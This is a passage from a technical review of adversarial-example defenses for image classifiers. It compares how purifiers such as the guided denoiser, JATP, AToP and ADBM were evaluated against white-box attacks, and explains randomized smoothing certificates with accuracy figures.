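Here Rⱼ is the attacker's j-th autoencoder. The attack used κ = 1 so that the target label would outscore the others by a margin and the images would transfer more easily. A second term made the images pass the detectors that MagNet uses to reject suspicious inputs. The images fooled the defender's copy of MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The mean L2 change was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for attacks on an unprotected classifier.

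Keeping the weights secret gave MagNet almost no protection, even with a random choice among purifiers. This doesn't prove that attacking through a substitute would work against a guided denoiser, because MagNet's autoencoders learn only from clean images. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who claims grey-box security test the defense with images computed through a copy of it.

Liao and colleagues have a stronger case that their defense works against attackers who don't know which defense they face, as in the NIPS competition. But the published version has public weights, so a defender who deploys it faces a white-box attacker by default.

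### After the attacks

Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defense papers in 2017 tested their defense against attacks designed specifically for it, but about a third did by 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. One of their main lessons is to attack the entire defense, including any preprocessing, whenever it is differentiable. The original tests of APE-GAN and the guided denoiser did not do this.

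A denoiser that withstands PGD through f(D(x)) isn't necessarily robust, because the attack may have been badly tuned. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested against an attack designed for them, and found a stronger attack on every one. The original attacks often used a loss that was hard to optimize, or one that an attacker could maximize without fooling the model.

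The original claim about the guided denoiser has also been repeated since the attacks on it. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) write that the denoiser makes the classifier more robust to both white-box and black-box attacks. Their entry closely follows the original abstract but omits the footnote, and the survey's 152 references include neither of the 2018 papers that reduced the denoiser's accuracy to 0%. The survey also describes MagNet as effective in the grey-box setting, without citing Carlini and Wagner's attack on it.

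Chattopadhyay and colleagues also list PGD among the attacks that the guided denoiser covers, but Liao and colleagues report no attack of that name. They use PGD to abbreviate their pixel guided denoiser, which probably explains the mistake. The survey gives the denoiser's best performance as 72.2%, which matches its accuracy on transfer images computed on Inception v4 at 16/255.

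## Can a denoiser be trained to withstand an attacker who knows it?

On the evidence so far, a denoiser can be trained to withstand an attacker who knows it only partly. Purifiers trained on attacks computed through the whole defended model keep some accuracy against a white-box attacker, whereas APE-GAN and the guided denoiser kept almost none. With one of the most carefully tested purifiers, about 48% of attacked CIFAR-10 images are classified correctly at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adversarially trained classifiers reach about 71% without a purifier. A denoiser can also support a mathematical proof that no small change will alter the answer, if the defender adds random noise to many copies of the image and uses the classifier's most common answer. The proof holds even against an attacker who knows every weight, but it covers only small changes and needs far more computing.

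### Recomputing the attack as the purifier learns

Shen and colleagues and Liao and colleagues attacked the classifier alone, stored the attacked images and fitted their purifiers to them. The alternative borrows the objective that Mądry and colleagues used to train classifiers. For a purifier D with weights θ and a frozen classifier f, it is

min over θ of E[ max J( f(D_θ(x + δ)), y ) ], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

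In the inner maximum, the defender attacks each batch of images by running PGD through the purifier and classifier together to find a harmful δ. In the outer minimum, the defender updates the purifier's weights to lower the loss on those attacked images. The defender then attacks the next batch using the updated purifier, so each attack is computed against the current weights.

The example with two pixels shows why this matters. The classifier there adds the two pixel values, and the clean images are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Suppose that the purifier is

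D(x) = (x₁ + b·x₂, 0)

with a single adjustable weight b. Training on stored FGSM images gives b = −1, which fits them perfectly. But the lowest score an attacker can reach from (1, 0) is 1 − ε(1 + |b|), and at b = −1 this is 1 − 2ε, no better than without a purifier. The min-max objective chooses the b that makes the lowest score as high as possible, which is b = 0, the purifier that discards the second pixel. In training, a new attack at b = −1 would raise the second pixel instead of lowering it, and fitting the purifier to that image would push b back towards zero.

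For real networks, the inner maximum has no such exact solution. PGD only approximates it, and a purifier trained against a weak attack may fail against a stronger one. Even so, the method worked on digits for Li, Tian and colleagues.

### Joint adversarial training

Zhou, Wang and colleagues built a purifier on this principle, called JATP for "joint adversarial training based pre-processing". Their attack uses gradients passed through the purifier to search for the change within the budget that moves the classifier's internal features as far as possible from those of the clean image. They targeted features instead of the class label because training on label-based attacks can make a defense overfit to particular perturbations.

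The training loss combines three terms:

- a pixel term, ‖D(x′) − x‖₂;
- a classification term, which raises the probability of the correct label and lowers that of the most likely wrong one;
- a feature term, which pulls the features of the purified attacked image towards those of the purified clean image and counts most when the classifier is unsure of the clean image.

When Zhou, Wang and colleagues removed either the classification term or the feature term, robustness dropped considerably. Removing the pixel term mainly made the purifier work less well with other classifiers.

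Training and testing used CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The classifier was a ResNet-18 already trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. All the test attacks used the weights of both the denoiser and the classifier, so the evaluation differentiates through the full pipeline. Accuracy was 79.0% on clean images, 46.1% under 40-step PGD and 43.3% under AutoAttack. With the same classifier, the guided denoiser, which was trained on stored attacks, had 17.4% accuracy under AutoAttack.

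The classifier was already robust, so these figures don't show how much of the robustness came from the purifier. A further test by Zhou, Wang and colleagues helps separate the two contributions by putting the same purifiers in front of a ResNet-18 that was trained with Mądry and colleagues' method and was not used to train any of the purifiers.

| Purifier | Clean images | PGD | Wasserstein attack |
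|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 43.3% | 24.4% |
| APE-GAN | 82.5% | 27.4% | 14.2% |
| Guided denoiser | 82.6% | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| NRP | 82.4% | 13.7% | 5.0% |
| JATP | 83.7% | 41.7% | 22.1% |

JATP did far less harm than the other purifiers, but classifiers still withstood attacks better without it. Across three adversarially trained classifiers and three attacks, adding JATP lowered accuracy under attack in all nine comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points, and raised accuracy on clean images by about one point or less. A variant that updated the classifier along with the purifier during training was more accurate under attack than the classifier alone in four of the nine comparisons, by less than a point each time.

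Testing a purifier with a new classifier is harder than testing it with the one that guided its training. Even so, a defender who already has an adversarially trained classifier gains almost nothing from the purifier in these experiments, which don't measure how JATP would affect a classifier without adversarial training.

### AToP: adversarial training with random damage

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, did start from ordinary classifiers. Their defense damages the image on purpose, then repairs it. The best-performing version adds Gaussian noise with a spread of 0.25 and blanks out a quarter of the image in small random patches. The purifier, a GAN that others had trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, then rebuilds the image for the classifier.

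They then fine-tuned the purifier with the classifier frozen. Write t for the random damage and x′ for the attacked image. The loss is

L(x′) + 0.1 · J( f(D(t(x′))), y )

where L is the GAN's original training loss. As Lin and colleagues print it, L compares the purifier's output with the attacked image x′ and not with the clean one. The purifier may therefore keep the perturbation, as long as the classifier still gives the right answer. Their formula also includes a maximum over perturbations, but in practice they used FGSM, a single step.

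The reported results are the best of any purifier in this section. On 512 random CIFAR-10 images attacked with AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy was 72.9% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 76.4% with the larger WideResNet-70-16. Fine-tuning raised the GAN purifier's accuracy from 59.6% to 72.9% and an autoencoder purifier's from 44.7% to 59.2%. On a ResNet-50, the defense kept 56.4% accuracy against a spatial attack it had not been trained on.

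The weakness is in the evaluation. Lin and colleagues report that AutoAttack averaged its gradients over the random damage, but they don't state whether those gradients passed through the purifier. In their ablation experiments the gradients didn't, because they used BPDA and set the purifier's gradient to 1, as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. That is a poor approximation for a network that receives a noisy image with a quarter of its pixels missing. A GAN is differentiable, so the attacker could use the real gradient.

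Some of the ablation results also suggest that the purifier overfitted to FGSM. A version that blanked out patches but added no noise had 92.0% accuracy on FGSM images but 36.7% under 20-step PGD with the same budget. With noise, accuracy was 89.8% and 84.6%. The noise evidently accounts for much of the robustness, but noise also makes a defense harder to test.

### Why the choice of attack changes the score

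Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured how much a weak attack can inflate a purifier's measured robustness. They re-attacked defenses that their inventors had tested with BPDA, this time using gradients from the whole defense. They computed these gradients exactly where memory allowed and otherwise through a shortened copy of the purifier. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the accuracy of DISCO, a purifier that isn't a diffusion model, fell from 47.2% to 0%. Three diffusion-type purifiers lost between 33 and 52 percentage points.

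AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained classifiers, was also a weaker attack than PGD on randomized purifiers, even when both averaged their gradients over many random draws. DiffPure, which uses an ordinary diffusion model without retraining it, kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.8% under PGD. AutoAttack adjusts its step size according to its progress, and randomness in the defended model's output probably disrupts this adjustment.

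The other randomized purifier in that comparison had a 26-point gap between AutoAttack and PGD. If gaps of 17 to 26 points applied to AToP, its 76.4% would fall to between 50% and 60%. This range is a guess based on other defenses. But Lin and colleagues' claim to beat the previous best purifier is already doubtful, because it relies on DiffPure's 71.3%, which later attacks cut to about 46%.

### ADBM: retraining a diffusion model on attacks

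The later attack on DiffPure comes from Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, who also designed a trained alternative. A diffusion model learns from clean images x mixed with Gaussian noise η:

x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · η

where a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number t grows. The network learns to predict η, and subtracting the prediction gives an estimate of x. If the image contains a perturbation δ, an ordinary diffusion model treats it as part of the picture. Enough noise would drown it, but would also destroy much of the picture.

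ADBM, short for "adversarial diffusion bridge model", trains the network to remove both. Rearranged slightly, the image that the network receives in training is

√a_t · (x + c_t·δ) + √(1 − a_t) · η

and the quantity it has to predict is

η + √( a_t / (1 − a_t) ) · c_t·δ

with c_t = a_T(1 − a_t) / ( a_t(1 − a_T) ), where T is the last step at which the defender adds noise. The share c_t is 1 at step T and 0 at step 0, so the perturbation is fully present when purification starts and gone when it ends. A network that predicted this quantity exactly would recover x at any step.

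To compute δ, Li, Sun and colleagues estimate the clean image in one step, pass it to the frozen classifier and run three steps of PGD on the classification loss. The attack therefore goes through the purifier and changes as the purifier trains. The network then minimizes its prediction error on the perturbed input. They keep t and η fixed within each training step, because otherwise each PGD step would attack a different random model and the attack would need many more samples.

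These choices account for most of the benefit. The full method reached 47.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 42.2% for DiffPure, which isn't trained on attacks. Leaving out the classifier when computing δ, or redrawing either t or η during the attack, made the training attacks weaker and lowered accuracy to between 43.7% and 44.3%, close to DiffPure's.

The evaluation is the most thorough of the three. Li, Sun and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD, averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each step and differentiated through every denoising step. To fit this in memory, they recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. Attacking one image required 400,000 passes through the network for the original DiffPure with 100 denoising steps. Doubling either the number of attack steps or the number of random draws didn't lower accuracy further.

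They also prove that the purified image will be close to the clean one if the training loss is small on the attacked image. But a white-box attacker looks for images on which the loss is large, so the measured accuracy of 47.7% is a better guide to how the defense performs against such an attacker.

Like the guided denoiser, ADBM transfers between classifiers. A version trained with a WideResNet-70-16 gave a smaller WideResNet 45.1% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.3% for a version trained with the smaller network itself. For a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, the figures were 28.9% and 30.9%.

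### Comparison with adversarially trained classifiers

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists three RobustBench entries for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and the best has 71.1% accuracy. The full leaderboard may include higher scores. The next table compares this figure with those of the purifiers at the same budget.

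| Defense | Clean images | Attacked images | Attack | Gradient through the purifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained classifier, best of three listed | not listed | 71.1% | AutoAttack | no purifier |
| JATP with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 79.0% | 43.3% | AutoAttack | yes |
| AToP with an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 | 92.0% | 76.4% | AutoAttack | not stated |
| ADBM with an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 | 91.9% | 47.7% | PGD, 200 steps | yes |

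Only one purifier appears to beat adversarial training, and its evaluation leaves doubt about the gradient. JATP's figure is lower partly because its classifier, ResNet-18, is a much smaller network than the others.

Adversarial training is less accurate than ADBM under types of attack it was not trained on. Li, Sun and colleagues tested an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 that had 70.7% accuracy under an L∞ attack at 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 8.5% under an L1 attack, which limits the sum of all the pixel changes, and to 29.0% under an L2 attack with a budget of 1. ADBM, which was also trained only on L∞ attacks, had 49.6% and 63.3%. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 50.3% accuracy under an L∞ attack at 4/255, against 25.2% for ADBM, but ADBM was again well ahead under the L1 and L2 attacks.

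Purification also takes longer than running an adversarially trained classifier, which needs only a single pass. On CIFAR-10, ADBM adds a network of 104 million parameters to a classifier of 267 million. With five denoising steps, purifying and classifying one image took 0.25 seconds on an NVIDIA 3090 graphics card. Using one step reduced this to 0.06 seconds but lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 47.7% to 45.7%. The original DiffPure took 4.4 seconds.

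### How much of the protection is randomness?

ADBM draws fresh noise for every image, so some of its accuracy may come from the attacker not knowing that noise rather than from removing the perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) separates the two effects by giving the attacker the random draws. It concludes that ordinary diffusion purifiers mostly evade attacks through randomness and have little ability to remove perturbations. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that accuracy falls to 16.8% in this test.

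Training on adversarial perturbations can help, but the effect depends on how the purifier removes noise. *PurSAMERE* (2026) tests a diffusion purifier on CIFAR-10 before and after such training, using a deterministic attack in which the attacker knows the defender's random draws. Accuracy rose only from 16.8% to 17.1% with a sampler that adds new noise at each denoising step, but from 5.0% to 39.2% with one that adds none. In the second case, the network seems to have learned to remove the perturbation itself. Attackers can't normally know the random draws, so the attack tests where the protection comes from more than it represents a realistic threat.

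Evaluation remains uneven in 2026. *PurSAMERE* also proposes its own purifier, reporting 67.9% accuracy under a 200-step BPDA attack against 47.7% for ADBM, also listed under BPDA. But Li, Sun and colleagues obtained the 47.7% with full gradients, a much stronger test, so the comparison favours the newer method. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that BPDA's substitute gradient is nearly right for blurring or JPEG compression, but not for diffusion purifiers, because they alter even clean images considerably.

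*AMRM-Pure* (2026), another new purifier, acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, but still uses it, with full gradients, to allow comparison with adversarial training. Limited memory is becoming a weaker reason to use approximate attacks, since *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes a way to compute the exact gradient with memory use that doesn't grow with the number of purification steps.

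### A vote that comes with a proof

Every accuracy figure above is the result of an attack, and a better attack could lower it. Randomized smoothing gives a figure that no attack can lower. The defender adds Gaussian noise n with spread σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common answer. With a denoiser in front of the classifier, the smoothed model is

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(D(x + n)) = c )

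Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the guarantee in 2019. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and suppose that p is above one half. Then no change to the image with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the curve lies.

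The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p. When an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies cross into regions with another label. The loss is greatest if the winning label's region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. Even then, the winning label keeps a probability of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

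which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. The argument uses only the noise and the probability p. Knowing the weights helps the attacker choose a direction, but the bound already allows for the worst one.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and 99% of noisy copies get the right label. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 0.58. If an attacker changes the image by an L2 distance of 0.5, at least 63% of the copies still get the right label, so the vote doesn't change.

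The denoiser is meant to raise p. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, and if the right label doesn't win a majority, no radius can be certified. The theorem applies unchanged to f(D(·)) because it is also a classifier, so a poor denoiser can shrink the radius or eliminate it but can't make the guarantee false. The protection comes from adding noise and taking a vote at test time. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder was trained on Gaussian noise but used without either step, which explains why it was as easy to attack as their other one. AToP adds noise at test time but doesn't take such a vote, so it has no certificate.

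### Trained denoisers and diffusion models

Salman and colleagues introduced this combination in *Denoised Smoothing* to certify existing classifiers, including commercial image-recognition services whose weights the defender can't see. Cohen and colleagues had instead trained the classifier itself on noisy images. Salman and colleagues came close to those results when they had access to the classifier's weights while training the denoiser, but fell clearly short without it. They call these cases "white-box" and "black-box" based on what the defender knows about the classifier, and the certificate holds against every attacker in both.

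Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model and trained nothing. The two kinds of noise match after rescaling. Multiplying a noisy copy x + σ·η by √a_t gives exactly the kind of image that the diffusion model saw in training at step t, provided that

σ² = (1 − a_t) / a_t

The defender solves this for t, uses the model to remove noise from that step and classifies the result. On ImageNet, the method certified 71% accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, which was 14 percentage points above the previous best by any method and 30 points above *Denoised Smoothing*.

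The large gain from a better denoiser fits the formula. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires the classifier to label at least 97.7% of an image's noisy copies correctly, so the image can't be certified at that radius if denoising errors cause 5% of the copies to be misclassified. Raising σ to 0.5 lowers the requirement to 84.1% but makes each copy harder to denoise.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) confirms that the certificate holds for any denoiser and classifier. It also notes that denoising in several steps is slower and lets errors accumulate, which can move the result away from the clean image.

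### What the certificate is worth at 8/255

The 71% certified on ImageNet and the 71.1% from RobustBench are close by coincidence. They come from different datasets, one is a guarantee and the other a test result, and they were obtained under different limits on the attacker. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker who changes each of them by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 1.74. A certified L2 radius of 0.5 on such an image rules out every L∞ attack only up to about 2.3/255. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, the same radius covers a change of about a third of 1/255 per value, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

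The number of votes limits the radius that can be certified, because the defender has to estimate p from a sample. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 that is 0.95, well short of 1.74, however good the denoiser is. With 1,000 copies, a unanimous vote gives a radius of only 0.62.

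The votes also account for most of the computing. Li, Sun and colleagues measured 0.06 seconds for one denoising step and one classification on CIFAR-10. At that speed, 100,000 copies would take 100 minutes per image if the defender processed them one at a time. Running many copies in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing.
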